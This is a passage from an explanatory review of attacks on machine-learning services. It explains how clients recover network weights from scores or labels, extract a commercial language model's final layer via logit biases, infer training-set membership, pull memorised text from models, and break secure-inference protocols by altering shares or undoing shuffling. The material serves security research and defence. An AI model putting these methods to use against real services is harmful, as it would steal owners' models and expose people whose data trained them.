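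With many neurons, the sign of a neuron's weights becomes hard to determine. A neuron with weights (2, −1) switching on changes the slope by the same amount as a neuron with weights (−2, 1) switching off, so the client cannot tell from the change which of the two happened.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this attack in 2020. They recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in less than an hour, using about three million queries. Their general method for finding the signs was to try every combination, which takes 65,536 attempts for a layer of 16 neurons and about 10<sup>77</sup> for a layer of 256. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover the signs in polynomial time and applied it to a network with 1.2 million parameters, but they assumed that the attacker already had all the weights except for their signs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis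 and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody could in practice recover the weights, even without their signs, beyond the third hidden layer.

Liu and colleagues found that, deep in a network, the available measurements often do not determine all of a neuron's weights, because too many neurons in earlier layers are off. They also found that kinks from later layers can look as if they came from the layer under attack. By correcting for both problems and improving the recovery of signs, they achieved the first complete attack from scores that runs in polynomial time.

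On a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, the attack took about 300 million queries and less than two hours. It recovered 99.7 per cent of the weights that can influence the output. On a quarter of the tested inputs, however, the output depended on at least one of the missing weights. On a network twice as wide, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

Some of the missing weights would have stayed hidden however many queries the client made. The weight from neuron A to neuron B affects the output only when both are on. To measure it, the client needs a point where B switches while A is on. No such point exists if A is off wherever B switches, though both may be on for other inputs. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. Doubling the number of measured points did not leave fewer unreachable weights.

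### Recovering a deep network from labels alone

A client that sees only labels cannot measure slopes in the output, but it can trace the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. This surface is flat as long as no neuron switches on or off, and bends where one does. The client follows the boundary to a bend and measures the direction of the surface on each side. Several bends caused by the same neuron determine its weights up to sign.

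Chen and colleagues published the first such attack in 2024, but it took exponential time. A year later, Carlini and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time, using a method that finds the signs by following the boundary further and observing which neurons switch next. But in their experiments on trained networks, the program testing this method used the target's internals, which a real client cannot access.

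The claim that the attack is polynomial also depends on being able to find a bend for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that trained networks contain neurons that are on for almost every input. Finding an input that switches one off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. The attacker cannot skip such a neuron, because it affects every later layer. Ito, Miura and Todo instead inferred its weights from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same answers as the original unless one of these neurons switches off.

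In September 2026 the same three researchers completed an attack on trained networks that uses only labels (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). It finds each neuron's sign without extra queries. A neuron's weights contribute to the direction of the boundary only on the side of a bend where the neuron is on. Comparing the recovered weights with the boundary's direction on both sides, over many bends, shows which side that is. In a separate test, in which the attacker already had the earlier layers, about 50 bends per neuron gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons.

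The complete attack worked on four networks trained on images of digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. It recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99 per cent of inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals for 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 test inputs made of random noise. Agreement could be different on real images, because a neuron that is almost always off for noise may be on more often for them.

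The query counts show how much depth and the loss of scores add to the cost.

| Target | Client sees | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier (2020) | Scores | 100,000 | 3 million | 30 |
| Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons (2025) | Scores | 6,800 | 300 million | 44,000 |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons (2026) | Labels | 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
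| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons (2026) | Labels | 14,100 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

Collecting bends took nearly all the queries in the last two rows, about 265,000 per bend. To measure the direction of the boundary, the client has to search along each of the 784 input dimensions on both sides of every bend. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 bends for the shallower networks and 400,000 for the deeper ones, which explains the twentyfold difference. At a thousand queries a second, the larger attack would take more than three years.

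Other researchers are making the attacks faster and more general. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up both the sorting of bends by neuron and the overall extraction by several orders of magnitude. It also covers LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for images. *Normal Alignment* (2026) presents another method that recovers all the signs in polynomial time. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) targets a convolutional network whose architecture the attacker does not know. Most earlier attacks assume a known architecture, fully connected layers, freedom to query any input, and very precise arithmetic.

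The last assumption matters for encrypted services because their arithmetic is often approximate. The network that Chaturvedi and colleagues copied used four-bit weights, and HE-OFT computes its highest score with an error of up to about 7 in 100,000. The original 2020 attack fails if the service rounds its scores to 32 bits, but Noman and colleagues designed a version that takes larger steps and tolerates rounding to about 18 bits on small networks. Some encrypted services also replace ReLUs with polynomials, as Xie and colleagues did, and a polynomial has no kinks to find. For now, a client who wants to copy an encrypted service's deep network would find it more practical to train a new network on the service's answers.

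### Recovering the last layer of a language model

Large language models have too many parameters for these methods, but their last step is linear, like the head in HE-OFT. The model turns the text so far into a list of, say, 4,096 numbers, then multiplies this list by a matrix, the *final projection layer*, to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. In 2024 *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* showed that a client could recover this matrix from a commercial service.

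Write *W* for the matrix and *h* for the list of 4,096 numbers. Each complete answer is a list of 100,000 scores equal to *Wh*, and so a weighted sum of the 4,096 columns of *W*. If the client collects answers to 5,000 different prompts, only 4,096 of them will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent answers reveals the internal width of the model, which its owner may not have published. The answers also determine the matrix, up to one ambiguity. For any invertible matrix *A*,

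$$W h = (W A)(A^{-1} h),$$

so the client cannot distinguish *W* from *WA*. A client of HE-OFT would not have this difficulty, because it computes the features itself and knows *h*.

However, the service returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, not all 100,000 scores. It also let clients add a bias to any token's score. By adding a large bias to an unlikely token, a client could push it into the list of most likely tokens and read its log-probability. Subtracting the bias and the log-probability of a reference token also in the list gave the difference between the two tokens' original scores. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary produced a complete answer.

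Kanpak and colleagues report that the attack costs a few tens of dollars and that the operators later restricted the combination of log-probabilities and biases. This made the attack harder but did not rule it out, since the 2024 paper also describes a version that needs only the chosen token. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *From Models to Services* that, in general, the interface determines how much an attacker can observe, and they list text, log-probabilities, embeddings and response times among what it may expose.

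The projection layer is only a small part of a large model, and recovering it does not let anyone run the rest. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters. The results for deep networks support this, since recovering 14,000 parameters took 106 billion label queries.

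### Training a language model on another model's answers

Copying a language model's abilities is much easier than recovering its parameters. The client writes a varied set of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce the same text. Engineers call this *distillation* and use it routinely on models they own. The client needs only the text of the answers. A single answer may be hundreds of tokens long, so it gives the copy far more to learn from than a class label would.

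According to a survey by Zhao and colleagues, such copies have matched and sometimes surpassed the original on the benchmarks that mattered to the attacker, often with little training data. Early attacks required millions of queries, but later ones needed far fewer because attackers chose prompts that revealed more. Clients can also copy a single skill, which takes a narrower set of prompts. Krishna and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, copied services based on BERT, an earlier language model, and their copies performed competitively. In another study in the survey, the copy was vulnerable to the same kind of misleading inputs as the original, so distillation can transfer weaknesses as well as skills.

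Commercial developers have accused one another of copying in this way. Zhao and colleagues mention models whose answering style, and even statements about their own identity, closely resemble those of another company's model. Some of these accusations remain in dispute. Resemblance is weak evidence of a deliberate attack, because a model can pick up another model's phrases from text on the public internet.

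None of this shows how many answers it takes to reach a given level of fidelity, which Kanpak and colleagues did measure. Two language models can have the same benchmark score and still fail on different questions. The client also usually starts from a capable pretrained model, so the copy's benchmark score reflects that earlier training as well as the answers the client collected. Separating the two effects would require training the same starting model on equally many answers from another source and comparing the results.

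## What can many answers reveal about the training data?

Copying a model does not by itself tell a client anything about a particular person. When Kanpak and colleagues copied HE-OFT's heads from labels, the attacker chose the inputs and used no organisation's records. The copied weights sort bank customers' questions much as the originals do. To show that one customer's question was in the training data, an attacker needs the question itself and an estimate of how the model would have classified it without training on it. A confident answer proves little by itself, because a good model is also confident about many records it was not trained on.

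An attacker who has both may need only one answer from the service. A query limit low enough to prevent copying can therefore still permit membership inference.

### Comparing models with and without the record

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate the effect of a record by training *shadow models*, which imitate the target model. Their *likelihood-ratio attack* has four steps:

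1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training data and trains many shadow models on random subsets. Half of the subsets include the record in question and half do not.
2. The attacker runs the record through every shadow model and notes *p*, the probability the model gives to the correct class. The attacker converts it to *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), because these values roughly follow a normal distribution.
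3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model, computes *s* from its answer, and divides the height of the first curve at *s* by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

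A large ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. Suppose the diagnostic service gives a patient's correct diagnosis a probability of 0.99, so that *s* is about 4.6. If the shadow models average 5 with the record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1, this answer is about 27 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. But if the record is an easy case, the models trained without it might average 4.6 instead of 2. The ratio is then about 0.9, so the same answer is no evidence of membership.

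Preparing the attack takes much more computation than repeating it. In most of their experiments, Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models, which took about six minutes each for the smaller image classifiers. The attacker can use the same shadow models to test every candidate record, since each record can be in half of the training subsets. A version that needs less computation trains shadow models only on other data and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high compared with theirs. This version performed only slightly worse.

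### Why average accuracy misleads

Earlier researchers usually reported an attack's average accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1 per cent of users and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05 per cent of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can reveal with confidence whether a particular user's data was in the training set.

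"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends judging an attack by its *true-positive rate*, the share of members it correctly flags, at a low *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the simplest attack flags any record on which the model's error is low. Its average accuracy was 59 per cent, against 64 per cent for the likelihood-ratio attack. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the simple attack found practically no members, while the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4 per cent of them. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, the likelihood-ratio attack found 27.6 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

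Another common summary is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It has the same weakness as average accuracy, since an attack that exposes a few people with certainty can have an AUC very close to 0.5.

### Attacks that see only labels

A service that returns only labels hides the probability *p*, but a client can instead estimate how far a record is from the decision boundary. Training on a record tends to push the boundary away from it. To estimate the distance, the client can send many slightly altered versions of the record and count how many keep the correct label, or increase the alteration until the label changes. If the record is farther from the boundary than it is in shadow models trained without it, the record was probably in the training data.

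Extra queries per record do not always help these attacks, even when the client sees scores. Carlini and colleagues tested an earlier attack that sends 100 noisy versions of each record and reads the scores, and found no benefit at low false-positive rates. Sending versions that the model may have trained on helped considerably. For example, image models often train on shifted or mirrored copies of each picture, and an attacker can query those copies too.

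A label-only attack called OSLO needs one query per record. The attacker uses its own models to alter the record so that the label should change if the original was not in the training data and stay the same if it was. Kanpak and colleagues cite a CIFAR-100 result in which OSLO found 6.7 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while the best earlier label-only attack found 0.3 per cent. Hiding the scores therefore does not reliably prevent membership inference.

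### Why HE-OFT's heads reveal little

OSLO did no better than guessing against HE-OFT, even though a client submits its own feature vector and an altered one reaches the head unchanged. Kanpak and colleagues also ran the likelihood-ratio attack on a copy of the head made from 200,000 labels, and on the head in plaintext. They built 64 shadow federations for each setting and tested 2,000 candidate records. For comparison, they attacked the model that the organisations would have obtained by combining and decrypting both their heads and their adapters.

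| What the attacker has | Task | AUC | Members found at a 1 per cent false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (OSLO) | Three text tasks | 0.47 to 0.52 | – |
| Copy of the head | Three text tasks | 0.48 to 0.50 | 0.9 to 1.7 per cent |
| Head in plaintext | Three text tasks | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.8 to 2.3 per cent |
| Disclosed model | Banking77 | 0.579 | 4.3 to 5.3 per cent |
| Disclosed model | CIFAR-100 | 0.690 | 7.2 to 8.5 per cent |

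The result for the plaintext head is the most informative, because no number of answers can reveal more than the head itself. But it comes from only one attack, and a better attack might reveal more. Only Banking77 allows a direct comparison with the disclosed model, because the experiments on HE-OFT's heads did not include CIFAR-100.

Overfitting probably explains much of the difference. A model overfits when it performs better on its training records than on new ones, and membership attacks detect this gap. HE-OFT's linear head averages contributions trained for only 200 steps each, so it has little capacity to fit individual records. The disclosed model also contains the combined adapters, which change the features inside the network and can fit individual records more closely.

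The image classifiers that Carlini and colleagues attacked fit this explanation, though not perfectly. All three classified every training image correctly, but they classified only 90, 65 and 60 per cent of new images correctly. The attack's AUC rose as accuracy on new images fell. At very low false-positive rates, however, the model with 90 per cent accuracy was easier to attack than the one with 65 per cent, so a model that performs well on new data can still expose some of its training records.

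An attacker can also learn more by seeing more of the training process. In ordinary federated learning, organisations train a shared model by exchanging updates over many rounds. Kanpak and colleagues cite an attack that combined one organisation's updates across rounds and found 25.3 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With a single snapshot, it found 0.18 per cent. HE-OFT uses a single encrypted upload, so such an attack has no series of updates to combine.

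One HE-OFT measurement looks much worse than the others because of how the organisations split their data, not because it reflects membership. Guessing that a record is a member whenever the head classifies it correctly gave an AUC of 0.72 on Banking77. Each organisation had set aside at least one example of every class it held, so the non-members included more examples of rare classes, which are harder to classify. The likelihood-ratio attack avoids this error because it compares each record with shadow results for the same record.

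Kanpak and colleagues also looked for leaks in the weights. If only one organisation has examples of a class, that organisation alone determines the class's row in the head, and the row contains a weighted average of those examples' features. They compared these averages with individual training examples. The averages were only slightly more similar to the closest example of the right class than to the closest example of another class, by 0.012 on a scale from −1 to 1. This difference was too small to identify a class or a record.

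These tests cannot rule out that a few people are exposed, because with about a thousand members and as many non-members, each result at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent depends on two to four records. All the shadow federations also divided the classes among the organisations in the same way, so the experiment does not show how leakage would change if one hospital held every record of a rare disease.

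### Was this document in a language model's training data?

For large language models, researchers usually ask whether a particular document was in the pretraining data. Many published attacks appeared to work well, but their tests often compared training documents from before a model's cut-off date with unseen documents from after it, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer topics or different wording. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Das and colleagues in which simple classifiers with no access to the language model outperformed the published attacks on several such tests.

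Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning membership at random. They worked with OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers published its training data and the order in which the model processed them. They repeated a training stage of 50 billion tokens, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair to insert. The developers' original run showed how the model behaved without the insertions.

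In 85 per cent of the pairs that contained new documents inserted only once, training raised the likelihood of the inserted document more than that of its partner. Even one exposure therefore affects the model, but usually too little to identify the document. Attacks that examined only the trained model had AUCs between about 0.52 and 0.57. Comparing the model with the original run raised the AUC to 0.767, but found only 3.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one candidate document in 500 were in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged at that threshold would be false alarms.

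No outsider would have such an ideal comparison model. An attacker who could retrain the model on the same data in a different order would do nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745. With only the published model from before this training stage for comparison, the AUC fell to 0.603. A statistic that accounts for how much the evidence varies from token to token raised the share of members found with the ideal comparison model from 3.8 to 8.8 per cent.

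Some documents were much easier to identify:

- Repetition strengthened the trace almost in proportion to the number of copies. Among research papers, the attack found 6 per cent of members after one exposure, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, though the figures for four and eight exposures rest on only about 100 pairs each.
- Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange stood out more than long texts. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52 per cent of them, against 5.5 per cent of full research papers.
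- Evidence adds up over a collection. With the ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on the collection four times out of five, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With the earlier published model, it took 87.

The collection test works only if the non-members are comparable to the suspected members. After training, the model also assigned higher probability to research papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. This increase was almost twice as large as the additional increase from insertion. An auditor without matched papers could easily mistake it for evidence of membership.

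In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied the likelihood-ratio attack to language models they had pretrained themselves. The attack could succeed, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Like Banaei and colleagues, they used models with at most one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The attacks that Banaei and colleagues tested also require the probability of each token, so a client that receives only text cannot run them directly.

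### Getting a model to repeat its training text

A language model may also output passages from its training data. A membership attack needs a candidate document, whereas a client that prompts the model repeatedly may obtain text it did not have before. Services often choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. If each response has a probability *p* of containing a certain passage, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in *n* independent tries is

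$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A passage with *p* = 0.001 is unlikely to appear in any one response, but a persistent client will probably see it:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 9.5 per cent |
| 693 | 50 per cent |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent |
| 4,603 | 99 per cent |

Repetition does not help if the service always picks the most likely token, because the same prompt then always produces the same text.

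Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) prove in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that adapting to earlier responses cannot raise a client's chance of success above the value this formula gives when *p* is the success rate of the best possible single attempt. After any sequence of failures, the next attempt still succeeds with probability at most *p*, so the chance that all *n* attempts fail is at least (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Adapting can help a client find the best prompt, but a client that already has that prompt can do no better than repeat it.

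They use this result to define a security level. A service is *(l, b)-inextractable* if any attacker who can only send prompts and read responses needs an expected 2<sup>b</sup> queries or more to obtain any protected passage of at least *l* tokens. The expected number of tries for a passage is 1/*p*, so the easiest passage to extract sets the level:

$$b = -\log_2 \max_z p_z.$$

A passage with *p* = 0.001 takes 1,000 tries on average, so *b* is about 10. At *b* = 32, the attacker needs about 4.3 billion tries. If the model always completes even one passage word for word, *b* is zero for the whole protected set.

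Measuring *b* by sampling billions of responses would be impractical, so Liu, Evans and Xiong estimate it from the model's ranking of possible tokens. They give the model the real text before each token and note where the correct token ranks. An attacker who controls the service's sampling settings could exclude every token ranked below the correct one and make the remaining choices equally likely. A correct token with rank *r* would then come up with probability 1/*r*. For a passage of four tokens with ranks 1, 2, 1 and 4, the probability is 1/8, so the attacker needs eight tries on average and *b* = 3.

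The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because a real attacker does not know the ranks and cannot change the settings for every token. But it may be too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the original preceding text is the best prompt. Experiments support this assumption but do not prove it.

The estimate was applied to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, with text from books as the protected set. At *b* = 32, a threshold of 4.3 billion queries, 20 per cent of the passages were extractable. Instruction tuning, followed by training that discourages word-for-word repetition, reduced this to 0.4 per cent. Restricting what the service exposes about token probabilities brought it down to 0.03 per cent. Most clients could not afford anywhere near 4.3 billion queries, so the 20 per cent does not mean that an ordinary client could obtain a fifth of the text.

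The settings a service allows also affect how much training data clients can extract. On web text, sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens kept the share of extractable passages at about 1.5 per cent, even after 100,000 tries each. If any token in a passage ranked outside the top 40, the model could never produce that passage at this setting.

Extracting any one of the protected passages is easier than extracting a particular one. With *M* protected passages, the guaranteed level can fall by up to log<sub>2</sub> *M*. If a service guarantees *b* = 32 for each of about a million passages, the guarantee against extracting at least one of them may be only *b* = 12, or about 4,000 queries.

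Membership inference and extraction can give opposite results for the same text, because membership inference depends on how much one record changed the model, while extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text. A model may recite a famous speech whether or not a particular copy was in its training data. Training on a rare record might raise its probability a thousandfold, from one in a trillion to one in a billion, and still leave it practically impossible to extract. Liu, Evans and Xiong therefore argue that a model that resists membership attacks still needs a separate test for extraction. They also found that models can produce passages that were not in their training data, so a matching output does not prove that the model trained on that document.

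### Facts about the whole dataset

Many answers can also reveal confidential facts about a dataset as a whole, such as the share of a hospital's patients who have a certain condition. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tested this kind of attack, called *property inference*, on language models they had trained further on conversations between patients and doctors. They set the share of female patients at 30, 50 or 70 per cent and tried to recover it from the models' responses.

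The simplest attack gave the model an opening, such as a patient saying that they had a medical question, and let it continue. The attack collected 2,000 responses to each of three openings, used another language model to classify the patient's gender, and calculated the share of women. This worked very well on models trained on both sides of the conversations. For Llama-3, the estimates were off by about one percentage point on average, and 500 responses were enough to bring the error below two points. Asking the same model directly for the percentage gave errors of 4 to 18 points.

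The attack was much less accurate when Llama-3 had learned only to produce the doctor's replies, with average errors between 6 and 24 points. Patients usually reveal their gender in their own messages, which this kind of training does not teach the model to write. Huang and colleagues then tried a stronger attack that uses shadow models trained on datasets with different shares of women. The attacker records how often each shadow model uses words such as "ovaries", and trains another program to predict the share of women from these frequencies. The average errors were then between 7 and 11 points, but the attacker needs similar conversations and must know how the owner trained the model.

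Collecting more responses reduces only the random error. With 500 independent responses, the standard error of an estimated share near one half is about 2.2 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of responses halves that error. But if the model's responses do not reflect the training data, the estimate stays wrong however many responses the client collects. About 10.6 per cent of the conversations concerned childbirth, and even the best estimates for this topic were off by 4.6 percentage points. Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had made the models less likely to produce text about it.

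## When does the protocol reveal more than its predictions?

Some attacks depend on the protocol and would fail against a trusted party. They let the client see or control a value inside the computation that a trusted party would have kept to itself, which can make the model far easier to copy. These attacks work when a condition of a security theorem does not hold, either because a client or server breaks it or because the designers relied on a condition that was never true. They therefore do not refute the theorems.

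### A client that changes its share

Hybrid protocols such as Delphi evaluate a network one layer at a time. After each linear layer, the client and server hold secret shares that add up to each output value. They feed their shares into a garbled circuit or a similar protocol, which applies the ReLU and gives them new shares of the result. Delphi's proof assumes a semi-honest client, which always passes on the share it received.

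*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed what a client can do by changing its share. Suppose a neuron's value is −3, and the server's share is 20 and the client's is −23. The ReLU should turn this value into 0, but the client adds 1,000 to its share and submits 977. The ReLU receives 997 and leaves it unchanged because it is positive. The two parties get new shares of 997, say 400 for the server and 597 for the client. The client then subtracts the 1,000 it added and continues with −403. The shares now add up to −3, as if the network had no ReLU at that point. The server cannot notice the change because the client's messages look equally random either way.

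If the client does this at every neuron, the whole network becomes a linear system, and the client can solve for the weights with ordinary algebra instead of searching for kinks.

The client can also use shifts to isolate a layer, whereas a purely linear network would reveal only the product of its layers' matrices. A large negative shift before a ReLU makes the ReLU's output zero, and the client can then add any number to its share of that output. To read the last layer, the client sets one of that layer's inputs to 1 and the rest to 0. The scores then equal that input's weights plus the layer's constants. Once it knows the last layer, the client can work out the one before by zeroing all but a few neurons at a time.

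The attack needed between 22 and 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that used only a model's answers, the 2020 method of Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. In a conference talk, Lehmkuhl and colleagues said their attack recovers the weights exactly. The number of queries it needs depends on the network's number of parameters, not its depth, and they tested it on networks 100 times deeper than the earlier attack could handle. They listed Gazelle, MiniONN, SecureML, EzPC and CrypTFlow2 among the vulnerable protocols, along with Delphi, which some of them had helped to design.

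### Reading a neuron when the service returns only labels

The attack in *Muse* uses scores. Returning only labels makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, as Chen and Fan (2022) showed in *SEEK*. Their attack also requires the client to alter its shares.

The client first uses binary search to find shifts that give two classes exactly the same score. It can easily check whether a tie still holds, because a tiny increase in either tied class's score makes that class the label.

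The client then tests one neuron at a time. Suppose the neuron's value before the ReLU is −3. If the client adds 2, the ReLU still outputs zero and the tie remains. Adding 3.1 makes the output positive and breaks the tie. The client searches for the threshold, finds 3, and concludes that the value was −3. For a positive value, say 5, the client subtracts some amount before the ReLU and adds the same amount back afterwards. These changes cancel until the amount exceeds 5.

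Once the client can read any neuron, it can solve for each layer as it would for a linear model, by setting all the layer's inputs to zero and then switching them on one at a time.

Chen and Fan tested the attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. It took an average of 45.8 queries per parameter, with an average error below 0.03 per cent. Ito, Miura and Todo's attack, which uses only the labels, took millions of queries per parameter on a far smaller network.

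The total for ResNet-18 is still about 536 million queries. At one query per second, a single client would need 17 years. But the attack recovers each layer independently, so many clients could divide the work.

Because the client can shift each neuron separately, it also learns the neuron's actual scale and its position in the layer, which no number of answers would reveal. Only the last layer keeps some ambiguity, because labels depend on the differences between scores.

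### Making the client use the right share

Lehmkuhl and colleagues fixed the problem by attaching an authentication tag to each of the client's shares. In the simplest form of this technique, the server chooses secret random numbers α and β, and the client receives its share *s* together with the tag

$$t = \alpha s + \beta.$$

A client that changes *s* by δ must also change the tag by αδ. It does not know α, so it has to guess, and the guess will almost certainly be wrong if the number system is large. *Muse* adds a second check before each garbled circuit. The client receives the encoded inputs it needs to run the circuit only if its share matches the tag.

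Once a query arrives, these checks make the protocol 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than its semi-honest equivalent and increase communication by 1.4 times. But most of the extra work happens in a preparation phase before the query. According to Lehmkuhl and colleagues, this phase requires about 20 times as much communication as Delphi's. *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) puts the overall computation and communication at at least 15 times Delphi's.

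Later protocols have reduced this overhead considerably. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) achieves the same protection as *Muse* with 23 to 29 times less communication and at up to 11.4 times the speed. Xu and colleagues made SIMC another 2.3 to 4.3 times faster. Mosformer (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) protects the language models BERT and GPT-2 against malicious participants and answers queries about as fast as the leading semi-honest systems. Speed is therefore a much weaker reason to assume that clients are honest than it was in 2021.

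A protocol with such checks can still become insecure if an engineer changes one of its components. Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026), in *CRISP*, examined combining SIMC with reusable garbled circuits, which process several inputs with the same encoded values. SIMC gives the client marker bits that indicate which ciphertext to open. In a single-use circuit these bits look random, but in a reused one the client can compare them across inputs and work out the values entering and leaving the ReLUs. It can then find a layer's weights by linear regression. Fang and colleagues recovered a fully connected layer this way with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The client sends only valid shares in this attack, so the authentication tags do not stop it. CRISP avoids the problem by replacing the garbled circuits, and needs up to 94 per cent less communication than SIMC.

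### When the client is supposed to see intermediate results

Some designs, including the 2007 one that Xie and colleagues discuss, deliberately show the client intermediate results. This saves time because a client can apply a ReLU to decrypted numbers almost instantly, whereas a server needs a slow computation to apply it to encrypted ones. SAFHIRE, a system that Biswas, Chartier and colleagues published in 2025, also hands this step to the client after every linear layer except the last.

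SAFHIRE's server secretly shuffles each layer's outputs before returning them, to stop the client from solving for the weights. The client can apply the ReLU to the shuffled list because the function acts on each number separately, and the server restores the order before computing the next layer. The server leaves only the last layer's outputs unshuffled, because the client has to know which class scored highest. SAFHIRE's designers argued that the encryption's noise and the shuffling together protect the model.

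Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, defeated this protection by rounding and sorting. All values in SAFHIRE are multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/256. The noise must be smaller than half a step for the client to decrypt correctly, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes it completely.

For example, take a layer with a step of 1, no constants, and the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 4 \\ 5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

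The client sends (1, 0) and decrypts 4.8, 2.3 and −0.1. It rounds these to 5, 2 and 0, which are the weights in the first column. It then sends (0, 1), decrypts 3.2, −1.4 and 3.9, and rounds them to get the second column, 3, −1 and 4. If the server shuffles every answer differently, the client cannot tell which weights share a row, so it sorts each column and keeps (0, 2, 5) and (−1, 3, 4).

Recovering a layer with *d* inputs takes *d* queries, plus an all-zeros query if the layer has constants. Without that extra query, the client gets each column with the constants added in and cannot always separate the two. No attack that works on every layer can use fewer than *d* queries, because fewer queries always leave some input direction untested, and the weights could differ along that direction without changing any answer the client received.

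Beyond the first layer, the server also reorders the client's input, so the client does not know which column it is reading. If that order stays fixed, *d* queries still cover every column once. If it changes with each query, the client will read some columns repeatedly before it has seen them all, so it needs on the order of *d* log *d* queries. The widest layer in Kim and Lee's main experiment has 576 inputs, which makes this about 5,400 queries.

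That experiment used ResNet-20, an image classifier with 270,000 parameters in 21 linear layers. Kim and Lee ran the attack on real ciphertexts from Concrete, the software that SAFHIRE uses, and recovered the sorted columns of every layer without error. The attack took 5,712 queries, about one for every 47 parameters. Each query is a message to one layer, and a single prediction involves a message to every layer, so the client might need far fewer than 5,712 complete predictions. In simulations, the attack also worked without error on nine larger image models with up to 86 million parameters.

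Kim and Lee's theorem guarantees only that a client can recover sorted columns, because it has to hold for any shuffling strategy. SAFHIRE keeps the same order throughout a session, so the rows of every column arrive in the same order. A client should therefore be able to recover the complete matrix, with the neurons renumbered.

Changing the order each time may not be enough either. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference (2026)* describes an attack on Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. If two shuffled lists contain nearly the same values, a client can match the entries and put both lists in a common order. Once it has enough lists in the same order, it can solve for the weights without learning the original order, which it could not feasibly guess for several hundred numbers. The nearly identical lists come from the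 small random errors that the protocol makes when it shortens numbers. The client cannot create them by changing its input slightly, because text consists of separate tokens.

### What the differential privacy argument missed

The SAFHIRE paper supported the shuffling with a theorem from differential privacy. If many people each add noise to their own data, shuffling the results protects each person better than the noise alone. In SAFHIRE, the decryption noise was supposed to serve as the individual noise.

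To test whether this protects the model, Kim and Lee define a game. The attacker proposes two models with different sorted columns, and a coin flip decides which one the server uses. The attacker then sends queries, chosen adaptively, and guesses the result of the flip. Its advantage is

$$|\,2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1\,|,$$

which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Against SAFHIRE, *d* queries are enough for an advantage of 1.

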